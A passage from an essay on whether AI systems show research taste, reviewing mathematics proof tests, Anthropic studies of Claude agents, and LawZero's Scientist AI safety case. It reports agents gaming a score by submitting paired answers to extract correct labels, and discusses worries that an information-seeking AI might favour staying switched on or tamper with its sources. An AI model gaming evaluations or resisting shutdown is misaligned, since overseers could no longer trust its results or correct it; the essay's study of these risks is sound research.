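So some of the choosing did move inside the run, where attempts are limited and judgement still matters. It is hard to say what kind of judgement it was. The First Proof test, whose proofs came from different systems, gives mixed evidence. On one problem, Abouzaid and colleagues found that three systems had succeeded by translating a proof the problem's author had already published for a similar question, which is close to imitation. On another, about equations with random terms, one system impressed the referees with an approach that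 differed from the human solution. Imitation explains this less easily, but either a learned sense for promising methods or explicit planning could have produced it.

Even if the model planned, it could have ranked lemmas purely by what they would help to prove, with no preference about what happens after the run. The choice of lemmas is therefore weak evidence for the worry about shutdown, though it may be good evidence that strong provers plan.

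A devaluation test could examine the model's planning directly. While the model is working on a lemma, an experimenter could tell it that the lemma no longer helps because a later step of the argument has failed, then measure how long it keeps working on the lemma. Ordinary runs must contain many similar cases, since a model often discovers for itself that a step won't work. Complete records would show what it did next, but OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues describe the summaries as compressed.

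### No agreed test for good questions

Better records of the proofs wouldn't show whether the model could have drawn up a good list of problems itself. In June 2026, the First Proof organisers tested only proofs because they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

The problem dates back to at least 2025, when Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* listed three mathematical activities that its author couldn't measure: making interesting conjectures, generalising known results, and applying techniques from one field to a seemingly unrelated one. The main achievement it reported was that Grok 4 was the best model yet at grinding out solutions to medium-hard high-school contest problems. About a year later, AI systems were solving famous open problems, but the First Proof organisers still had no way to measure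 the quality of a system's questions.

One reason is that a proof can be judged by itself. The First Proof referees met for two days in June and graded 39 solutions, mainly on whether they were correct. If they had been grading new conjectures, they could have checked whether each one was already known or obviously false. But its interest would have been a matter of opinion, on which Bloom expects mathematicians to disagree, and it might have taken decades to find out whether it was fruitful.

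## Anthropic's measurements of research judgement

Better evidence about how AI systems choose what to try next comes from AI research, where companies can watch their own models at work. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. None of it is about choosing mathematical questions. An AI researcher can usually test an idea by training a model and measuring the result, often within hours, whereas a mathematician whose proof attempt fails may have nothing to measure.

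The evidence is still relevant to choosing problems, especially to abandoning dead ends. Someone whose experiments keep failing has to decide, as a mathematician does, whether the idea is wrong or needs more time. In AI research, detailed logs record these decisions, so others can study when a researcher or a model changed direction and what happened next.

### Detours in 129 research sessions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a study of sessions from January to March 2026 in which the company's researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, Anthropic identified a moment when the researcher sent the work off course for a while. Various Claude models read only the work from before that moment and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged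 whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice in 51% of the 129 moments (about 66). Mythos Preview, from April 2026, beat it in 64% (about 83). Each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the models probably improved, but by an uncertain amount.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose a good next step 70% of the time, independently of each other. When the researcher chooses badly, the model will still choose well 70% of the time, so a comparison using only those moments will make the model seem much better than the researcher, even though they are equally skilled.

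Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choices mainly as a baseline for comparing models. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose all research consisted of these two kinds of moment and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview. The judge would then prefer the model's suggestions more than half the time only if more than about two thirds of moments were of the first kind (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% is about 50%). Anthropic gives no figure for how common those moments are.

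Claude may also have suggested some of the researchers' choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. 86% of the time, they chose the option that the experimenters had randomly assigned the agent to favour. The researchers in the 129 sessions worked with a similar agent, so a detour could have begun with a suggestion from Claude.

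The study is indirect evidence about whether models can leave dead ends, because they read each session only up to the point where it went wrong. They had to avoid a bad direction, which is like the pruning Gowers describes, but they didn't have to notice, after hours of work, that they were already in one. Anthropic still lists recognising dead ends among the areas where people have an advantage, along with choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

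The comparison also can't show how the models chose. A model that has learned from many accounts of debugging could pick a sensible next step because that step resembles ones that worked before, or because the model worked out what each step would reveal.

### Nine agents and a fixed score

Anthropic also gave AI agents a longer project, in which they made all the day-to-day decisions. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the proportion of a performance gap that a method recovers:

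gap recovered = (trained model's score − weak teacher's score) / (score after training on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60%, and the strong model would score 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 64.6% recovers 23% of the gap, and one that gets it to 79.4% recovers 97%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results. They recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

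People chose the problem and the scoring rule. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the team deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most problems in AI alignment don't have. The team also gave each agent a different, intentionally vague starting direction. Even this small amount of selection by people made a large difference. Without it, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under 69% of the gap.

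The agents dropped many ideas themselves. They did much worse when Claude generated a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because they spent computing time on ideas they would otherwise have dropped after early bad signs. A fixed workflow also hurt their results. When they were free to organise their own work, they tested a doubtful assumption with little compute before committing to a full training run. Wen and colleagues observed these effects in development runs and didn't confirm them at full scale.

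The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. People with ordinary research taste might have dropped those directions too early. Wen and colleagues therefore think it is debatable whether this kind of research needs taste or only a wide variety of attempts. A similar argument supports attempting thousands of open problems in mathematics. In both cases, making many attempts helps only if there is a way to tell the good results from the bad.

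Here the score sorted the methods, but a high score didn't guarantee that a method would be useful elsewhere. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics tasks and 47% on coding tasks. One of the leading methods brought no significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using the company's own training systems.

The agents' cheating gives some evidence about how they chose. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Agents estimated which five answers they were least sure of. For each of these, they submitted both possible answers, leaving everything else unchanged, and learned the correct one from which version scored higher. None of the researchers had predicted this, and the team disqualified those entries.

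A stored preference for promising methods doesn't easily explain this behaviour, because changing one answer is useful only for its effect on the score. The agents may have been imitating similar tricks they had read about from machine-learning competitions. But they seem to have chosen the change for its outcome, a higher score, which the researchers wanted only as a sign of good research.

### Judging proposals nobody has carried out

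In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested a kind of judgement that has no such score. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers in the field rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each prompt. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

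The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and rated them at least two points apart. AI models had to predict which proposal the researcher preferred.

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, did best, at 60%. The other models scored as low as 41%, and all their results were within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about ten points. Using ratings from people who hadn't taken part in the same discussion, Baig and colleagues estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

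The human figure depends heavily on which pairs are included. When ratings of any confidence were counted before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Keeping only confident ratings made after a discussion raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a gap of two points raised it further. The 77% therefore describes clear cases that researchers had discussed, whereas the models had no discussion.

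From the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, 21% to different weightings of importance, tractability and novelty, and 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal. The first two causes roughly match the chance of success and the value of a solution in the earlier example with problems A, B and C. So researchers argue about outcomes when they have to justify a choice to a colleague, though they may have made the choice by instinct.

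The models gave a lot of weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, even though the instructions were not to focus on this. Their explanations relied on it 42% of the time when both proposals came from the same prompt, compared with 5% when the prompts differed. Removing the prompt improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared one.

This resembles a failed devaluation test. Language models learn in training that a good response answers the request, and they kept applying that standard even when instructed not to focus on it. They may also have misunderstood the instructions, but nobody checked this separately. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different prompts, where this habit mattered less.

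Fable 5 also improved from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting, which suggests it was reasoning about the proposals as well as recognising good ones. By contrast, the journal-tier models of Gong and colleagues did better when trained to answer directly. But Fable 5 was the only model that improved with extra effort in both formats that Baig and colleagues tried.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (November 2026), Hall and Myers evaluated the choice of a question separately from the design of a study to answer it. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. AI graders and doctoral students compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by the political economist James Snyder, without knowing which were which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which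 proposal would teach people more about something important.

From January 2026 onwards, nearly all new models beat Snyder's papers on design, but most lost on the research question. According to a Chinese news report on the test, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's best model won 93% of the design comparisons, but no OpenAI model won more than half of the question comparisons. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was clearly better than the human baseline on questions.

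The field and the graders were the same for both judgements, so the subject matter probably doesn't explain the gap. But the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful target in their field, or that people may value a question partly because a human asked it.

### Why the results diverge

The newer result most favourable to AI comes from a test in which someone else chose the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill mattered less.

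Anthropic scored each model by dividing the computing time an expert would need to reach a given result by the computing time the model needed. If an expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Anthropic recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

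AI models can be more than twice as efficient as experts in one test and barely better than guessing in another. The use of newer models explains only part of this gap, because Opus 5 scored near chance in the TASTE comparison but was about level with the experts, at 1.12, on four of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks.

Feedback probably explains more. In those tasks, the model gets a score after each experiment and can correct its mistakes. A model comparing two proposals has to judge them before anyone has tried either. Jaffe and Sherburn tested something close to this by hiding the scoring rule and the scores on the same four tasks. Opus 5's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts weren't tested on the harder version.

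When models are scored on experimental results, they can beat an expert by any margin, but a benchmark of expert preferences counts every disagreement with the expert as an error. TASTE would therefore mark a model wrong for preferring an unpopular proposal, even if the model foresaw that the proposal would succeed. The study of detours is flawed for different reasons, because its judge knew the outcomes and Anthropic chose moments that favoured the models.

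None of the experimental tests measures whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. The agents that recovered 97% of the gap and the models in Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks all started with a problem and a score. In the political science test, models did have to come up with new questions, and most still did worse than the human papers.

### When to stop

Even after choosing a problem, a researcher has to decide when to give up on an approach. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the approach is sound. If it is, it succeeds in any given week with probability 0.25, and if it isn't, it never succeeds. Success adds 10 to the payoff, and each week of work subtracts 0.5.

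Every failed week makes it less likely that the approach is sound. After k failures,

chance it is sound = (0.4 × 0.75ᵏ) / (0.4 × 0.75ᵏ + 0.6)

The expected benefit of one more week is this chance multiplied by 0.25 and then by 10.

| Failed weeks so far | Chance the approach is sound | Expected benefit of another week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
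| 4 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

After three failures, the benefit of another week is about 0.55, slightly above the level needed to justify it. After four, it is about 0.44, so a planner stops. The planner has no reason to continue in the hope of a better week later, because each further failure would lower the benefit again.

A chooser with the fixed rule "drop it after four failures" handles approaches of this kind identically, without needing to know what success is worth or how likely it is. Watching the two choosers therefore wouldn't show which one was using the fixed rule.

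The planner and the fixed rule would act differently if the value of success changed. If success were worth 20, the planner would continue until the seventh failure. If its value fell from 10 to 5 after two failed weeks, perhaps because another team had published most of the result, one more week would be worth only 0.34 and the planner would stop immediately. The fixed rule would stop after four failures in both cases.

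The reason for a failure also matters. If a programming error ruined the fourth week, that week gives no evidence about whether the approach is sound. The planner would still put the chance at 0.22 and try again, while a chooser that only counted failures would give up.

Wen and colleagues describe a similar case. A simple evolutionary search, which judges ideas only by their scores, might abandon a direction after one training run became unstable. An AI agent could read the logs, fix the settings and get a good result from the same direction. They give this as an illustration and don't report how often it happened. An agent could also have learned "ignore failures caused by bugs" as a rule, without calculating anything.

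Jaffe and Sherburn saw less encouraging behaviour in Fable 5.1. It rarely abandoned an idea while an experiment was running, and when it did cancel an experiment, the reason was usually a bug. It tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much the results varied by chance, then disregarded any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, so it was less able to tell whether an idea had worked.

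Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a version of Opus 5 that couldn't sit idle during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. Its behaviour differed from the ordinary version's: it often predicted the numerical result and listed the conditions under which it would stop the experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement.

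A model that writes down what it expects and uses that to decide when to stop appears to be planning. But when it later applies that stopping condition, it is following a fixed rule, just as someone could calculate the four-week limit once and never recalculate it. An experimenter could lower the value of the result after the model has written its stopping conditions, then see whether the model revises them.

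Stopping at the right time can also look like a mistake afterwards. In the example, about one in six of the approaches the planner drops after four failures is sound. A judge who knew which ones were sound, like the judge in the study of detours, could blame the planner for decisions that were correct given the evidence.

### Abandoned approaches in mathematics

There is much less public evidence about how AI systems give up on approaches in mathematics. The main source, apart from Gowers's impressions of ChatGPT, is the ten summaries that OpenAI published of its model's reasoning with the October 2026 release. OpenAI calls these summaries "reasoning traces", a name Leech and colleagues object to.

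All ten summaries accompany proofs that OpenAI released, so none covers an unsuccessful run. The stopping example requires knowing how much effort a model had spent on one method before switching to another, what it had learned from the failures, and how much of its budget remained. Even a summary that mentions a failed approach leaves out most of this, so the same description could fit a model that gave up after two failures or after twenty.

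By default, the agents in Anthropic's experiment log the negative results and dead ends that researchers usually leave out of publications. Wen and colleagues suggest using these logs to train future agents.

That could also make up for the shortage of examples of giving up in published proofs, which was one reason Gowers gave for expecting language models to be bad at it. A model trained on thousands of complete mathematical runs, including failures, might learn to recognise a dead end by imitation. Its skill at stopping would then be weaker evidence of planning, unless the model also responded correctly when the value of the result changed.

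## Scientist AI: a proposal to choose questions without goals

Anthropic's agents chose what to try next in pursuit of a score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that could help choose experiments without having goals of its own. It would model the world and answer questions about it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

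If Scientist AI worked and chose good problems, it would show that doing so doesn't require a mind that prefers some futures to others. The case for it currently rests on a research plan and a set of formal requirements, so it has to be judged as an argument.

### Prediction without preference

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and gives each one a weight. An inference machine then uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data and is short. Each extra bit needed to state it halves its starting weight.

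Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goal-directedness. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would gain one if its designers gave one class double weight. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only by reporting probabilities.

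### Scoring an experiment by what it would teach

To choose experiments, the system would look for those most likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. The usual measure is expected information gain:

expected information gain = present uncertainty − expected uncertainty after the answer

Uncertainty here is entropy, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all theories, where p is a theory's probability. Four equally likely theories have an entropy of 2 bits. The table compares three yes-or-no questions about them.

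| How the theories' predictions divide | Expected uncertainty after the answer | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One and three | ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| All four agree | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The even split is best if the answers are reliable. If an instrument gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, the even split would yield only 0.53 bits, less than a reliable answer to the uneven question.

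Real research involves too many theories and experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate the gain. For each training example, the system picks an experiment and a theory, then simulates a result as if that theory were true. The network's target is the logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability under that theory to its probability averaged over all the theories. For the even split, the ratio is always 1/0.5 = 2, which gives 1 bit. For the uneven split, the target is 2 bits a quarter of the time and 0.42 bits otherwise, for an average of 0.81 bits.

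A second network would propose experiments, favouring those with a higher estimated gain. People would then run or simulate them and add the results to the data.

A system that chooses questions by this formula is a planner, because it works out what each answer would leave unsettled and ranks those outcomes. But the outcomes are states of knowledge, and it has no preference about which theory turns out to be true.

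The trained estimator, which takes a description of the experiment as input, is closer to a stored value. Suppose new data rule out two of the four theories, and the remaining two predict the same answer to the even-split question. The true gain is now zero, but the estimator would still return 1 bit until someone retrained it or added the new data to its input.

### LawZero's safety case

LawZero has since concentrated on showing that the predicting part would be safe. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a non-technical overview of a design in which a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator checks them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) followed in July with the formal version, and sets out two main requirements for the estimator, which it calls the Predictor.

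One requirement is that the training data present most text as a record that somebody said something, and only measurements, computations and proofs as facts. The Predictor would then have to explain why people write what they write, including text that expresses goals, without learning to write it. The other requirement, consequence-invariance, is that training never rewards or selects a Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers.

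Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ R × C

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group with similar error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number directly in practice.

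Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But a Predictor with a hidden aim would make those errors together, so the probabilities can't be multiplied in the case that worries people most. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but it does assume that training won't favour such Predictors much. Consequence-invariance makes this assumption plausible without proving it.

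### What a proof would teach

Expected information gain is hard to apply to mathematics because it is zero for every proof if the reasoner is ideal. Such a reasoner already knows every consequence of its axioms, so it gives every theorem a probability of 1 before seeing a proof. An experiment can still surprise it, because the laws of logic don't determine the result.

The safety case's training target gives a probability of 0 or 1 to proven theorems and anything else that follows deductively from the data. The actual Predictor would be less certain because its computing power is limited. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called this computational uncertainty, which more computation can reduce without new data. To score mathematical questions, the system would have to measure this uncertainty, which the safety case leaves to future work.

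In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described logical induction, a theory of uncertainty about logical facts. It treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. For a digit of π that is too hard to calculate in the time available, it eventually gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 0.1, provided the digits have no pattern a fast program could exploit. However, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it is far too slow to use.

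Uncertainty of this kind makes a question's score depend on how much thinking the system has already done. Suppose it gives conjectures A and B a probability of 0.5 each and sees no connection between them, so settling A would provide no information about B. Now suppose the system notices that A implies B, which rules out the case where A is true and B is false. If the other three cases are equally likely, B has a probability of 2/3, which corresponds to 0.92 bits of uncertainty. A proof of A would also prove B, while a refutation of A would lower B's probability to 0.5, so the expected uncertainty about B falls to 0.67 bits. Settling A is now expected to provide 0.25 bits of information about B, although nobody has proved either conjecture.

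The formula also leaves out the chance of getting an answer. A laboratory experiment usually produces some result, but a year of work on A may produce none.

Bengio's group suggests a way for the system to reduce its uncertainty. A component called the Explainer would propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor would estimate the probability that each is true. Suppose the Predictor gives a conjecture a probability of 0.6, and the Explainer then proposes a three-step sketch in which each step has a 0.95 chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The whole sketch is right with a probability of about 0.86. If the conjecture still has a probability of 0.6 when the sketch is wrong, its new probability is 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.6, or about 0.94.

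The Explainer would therefore choose lemmas, which is one of the tasks Gowers thinks require taste. It would learn which statements tend to help with a given question, so it could choose lemmas by stored value. It would choose them only to help answer the question somebody had asked.

### Whether seeking information is itself a goal

Someone could object that maximising information is an aim like any other, and that a system with this aim might prefer futures in which it stays switched on. Schmidhuber similarly noted that a curious system could gain by extending its own life. Bengio and colleagues themselves raise the related worries that an oracle maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions could benefit from making the world more predictable, and that a system designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information.

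Their own definition of a goal supports the objection. A system that maximised information would have no preference among the four theories, but it would prefer a world where somebody tests them to one where nobody does.

They reply that Scientist AI would never learn from its effects on the world. It would train on a fixed set of data and change only its own parameters. The 2026 safety case likewise says that training would penalise a wrong forecast but give no credit for making a forecast come true. The system would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to carry out a plan over several answers. When it designed experiments, its designers would exclude tampering from the options and treat the system's computations as outside the world it was reasoning about. A second copy could check proposals for harm.

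The point about training seems strong for the Predictor, because a network that never gets credit for changing the world has little opportunity to learn to do so. It also partly applies to the network that proposes experiments, which would learn from simulated rather than real gains. But that network could recommend something terrible without having goals. Releasing a new virus in a city would answer many questions in epidemiology, so the formula could give it a high score. The harm check is meant to stop such proposals. The danger is smaller in pure mathematics, because most proposals would be attempts to prove something.

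### Scoring a question and acting to answer it

Scoring a question means giving it a number on request. Acting on a question means taking steps to get it answered, such as running a proof search, asking for more computing time or persuading people to work on it. If someone deleted the highest-scoring question from the list, a system that only scored questions would score the rest, while one that was trying to get that question answered might put it back.

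In LawZero's design, a separate program called the Scaffold does any acting. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how the Scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while the Predictor estimates their consequences. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the combination may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't, and their theorem doesn't cover the safety of agents built this way. This partly concedes Yudkowsky's point that a system that reasons well about hypothetical plans needs little modification to produce dangerous plans. The 2025 paper even describes how a user could do this, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out the answers.

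The separation is harder to maintain in mathematics than in a laboratory. A chemist has to mix the chemicals, but a computer can score a thousand conjectures and immediately start trying to prove the best ten. Under the safety case, the Predictor could use tools only to reduce its error on the current question. That could cover a short proof search, but it doesn't fit a months-long research programme, where much of the value of today's work lies in questions nobody has asked yet.

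### Who supplies importance

Expected information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty, which can be very different from how important the answer is. As with Bengio and Whitammer's criterion, somebody has to decide which statements count.

One way to include importance is to choose targets, give each a weight, and multiply the information gained about a target by its weight. Suppose mathematicians give conjecture B a weight of 8 and the parity of a distant digit of π a weight of 0.01. Settling A, which provides 0.25 bits about B, scores 0.25 × 8 = 2. Calculating the digit provides a full bit about its parity but scores 0.01. Without the weights the mathematicians chose, calculating the digit would rank above settling A.

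The Predictor couldn't easily supply the weights as facts. Bengio and colleagues give "Red is the best color" as an example of a preference phrased as a factual claim. Their system would record only that a particular person said it. "This is the most important problem in number theory" looks similar. The Predictor could estimate how many number theorists would agree, or how many later papers will use the answer, but people would have to decide which of these estimates should guide the choice.

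Even a forecast of a conjecture's importance can affect what it predicts, though a forecast of its truth can't affect whether it is true. Suppose the system publishes an 80% chance that a conjecture will become central to its field, and so many mathematicians start work on it that the chance really is 80%. If the system had published 10%, they would have ignored the conjecture and the chance would have been 10%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so the system can't use accuracy to choose between them.

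LawZero's design leaves such choices to the Scaffold. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that the Scaffold has to follow criteria that somebody wrote in advance and that others can audit. For the two forecasts, those criteria would have to specify whether it is better for mathematicians to work on the conjecture. LawZero designed the Predictor not to make that judgement of importance.

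## AI systems that propose their own research directions

LawZero's design leaves the choice of aims to people and to a program they can audit. Other developers want a system that finds its own questions, and a few AI systems have already moved from one problem to the next or started projects that nobody assigned. In each case people had written instructions beforehand, which often specified more of the aim than the results suggest.

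### A prediction about OpenAI's model

On 23 October 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted a mid-October essay predicting that AI companies would try to establish that their newest systems showed early signs of research taste in mathematics. In the predicted scenario, OpenAI would give an internal model called "Bel" one problem from a mathematician's area, then report that the model had found and exhausted all the related problems in that person's research programme by itself.

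OpenAI doesn't appear to have shown this by early December. Its October release, which came out before the essay, contained answers to questions the company had given the model. OpenAI attributed the results only to "an internal frontier model", so it isn't clear whether that model was Bel.

The company's major results in November also answered old questions. On 24 November, OpenAI settled whether the exponent for matrix multiplication could be lowered. A system looking for problems around its own work might well have asked this, but Aaronson traces the search for a lower exponent to the late 1960s.

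A day earlier, Anthropic and then OpenAI had proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The determinant and the permanent are two ways to turn a square table of numbers into a single number. Computing the determinant takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size, and Valiant conjectured that computing the permanent takes more. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that people have considered the conjecture a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The two companies published their proofs on the same day, which suggests that both were working through the same famous problems.

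Even if OpenAI did give the predicted demonstration, exhausting a research programme would be weak evidence of taste, because a model that attempts every related problem doesn't have to rank them. A better test would give the model enough computing time for a fifth of the problems, and ask the mathematician to write down beforehand which ones they would skip. The mathematician would still have supplied the overall aim, since the model would be continuing their research programme.

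### From one conjecture to related problems

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) has come closer to this. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a research system that ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model on a well-known problem about quantum computing. On the third day, the system had a complete proof, which Lean accepted. PSI then had the system work on related open problems, and while working on them, it improved the original result twice.

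The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives this example:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ always changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and doesn't change f otherwise, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. If the conjecture is true, some bit has a fairly large influence, however many bits there are, unless the polynomial hardly varies or has a very high degree.

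*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that, for polynomials of degree d with a fixed amount of variation, the proof guarantees an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. Doubling the degree therefore divides the guarantee by 64. If the exponent were 8, doubling the degree would divide it by 256. A lower exponent gives a stronger result, so anyone with such a proof will naturally ask whether the exponent can be reduced. If the system's two improvements were reductions of this kind, a habit of trying to lower the latest exponent would have been enough to suggest them.

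PSI chose the conjecture and decided that the system should go on to related problems, but it doesn't say in its summary of the run who picked those problems. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), a news report, adds that AI wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proofs. Writing a precise statement of a conjecture is different from deciding that it is worth proving. PSI's David Turturean reviewed the paper and takes responsibility for its correctness.

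It is also unclear how much of the system's direction came from the model. PSI ran the model inside its own software, called a harness, and Aaronson doesn't know what part the harness played. A harness could regularly prompt the model to list open problems near its last result. The model would then choose the next problem, but the programmers would have made it look for one.

Several earlier systems were designed to generate their own tasks. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that the language model in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* proposes its own tasks because the designers made task generation a stage of the system. Voyager, an agent that explores the game Minecraft, likewise gets its goals from a component that prompts a model to suggest them.

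The choice to work on the conjecture reveals little about a researcher's reasons. Aaronson and Ambainis cared about it because it implied that, for yes-or-no questions on most inputs, quantum computers can't read the input vastly fewer times than classical computers do. Some later researchers built whole programmes around it with little interest in quantum computing. A model trained on all their papers could learn that the problem was important without adopting either group's reasons.

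### Agents given no task

Researchers can also give a model no problem to solve and watch what it does. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from four companies three times each, with ten cycles per run. Each agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator. At the end of each cycle, it wrote a private note, which it received at the start of the next.

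All 18 agents found something to do, in one of three broad patterns. Seven began projects, four ran experiments on their own thinking, and seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. All three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and all three of its o3 produced projects, while Anthropic's Opus 4.1 wrote about its own nature in every run.

One o3 agent came close to choosing a mathematical project. It started with ant colonies, which inspired search algorithms where simulated ants mark good routes with pheromone. The agent proposed adding a negative pheromone to mark bad routes. It derived equations for a two-route model, worked out when the system would be stable, and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so it went through the steps in text and found four bugs.

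This looks like a small research programme, with a question, a theory and a planned experiment. Researchers had already published much the same idea by 2002, under the name anti-pheromone, so the agent may have recombined what it had read, although plenty of human research starts that way too.

Szeider also gave the agents an aim. In the prompt, Szeider told them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted, but also described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them that they must proactively choose what to explore. An agent that picked ant colonies was choosing a topic to serve that aim. Szeider thinks that the patterns probably reflect training data and the models' design. Most of the models also ran with settings that leave little room for random variation, which makes the consistency across runs less surprising.

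With shorter prompts, models did much less. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) put ten models in simulated public-service workplaces, such as a city dividing a budget or a hospital planning its staffing. The files contained unfinished work, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the records. The prompts were "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task."

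The agent read the workplace records in 96.9% of these runs, but in 80.3% it wrote no file and continued until it ran out of turns or time. Agents used more than a quarter of all turns in the study to reread files. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, 86.0% of runs produced something, although only half of the agents read the records first.

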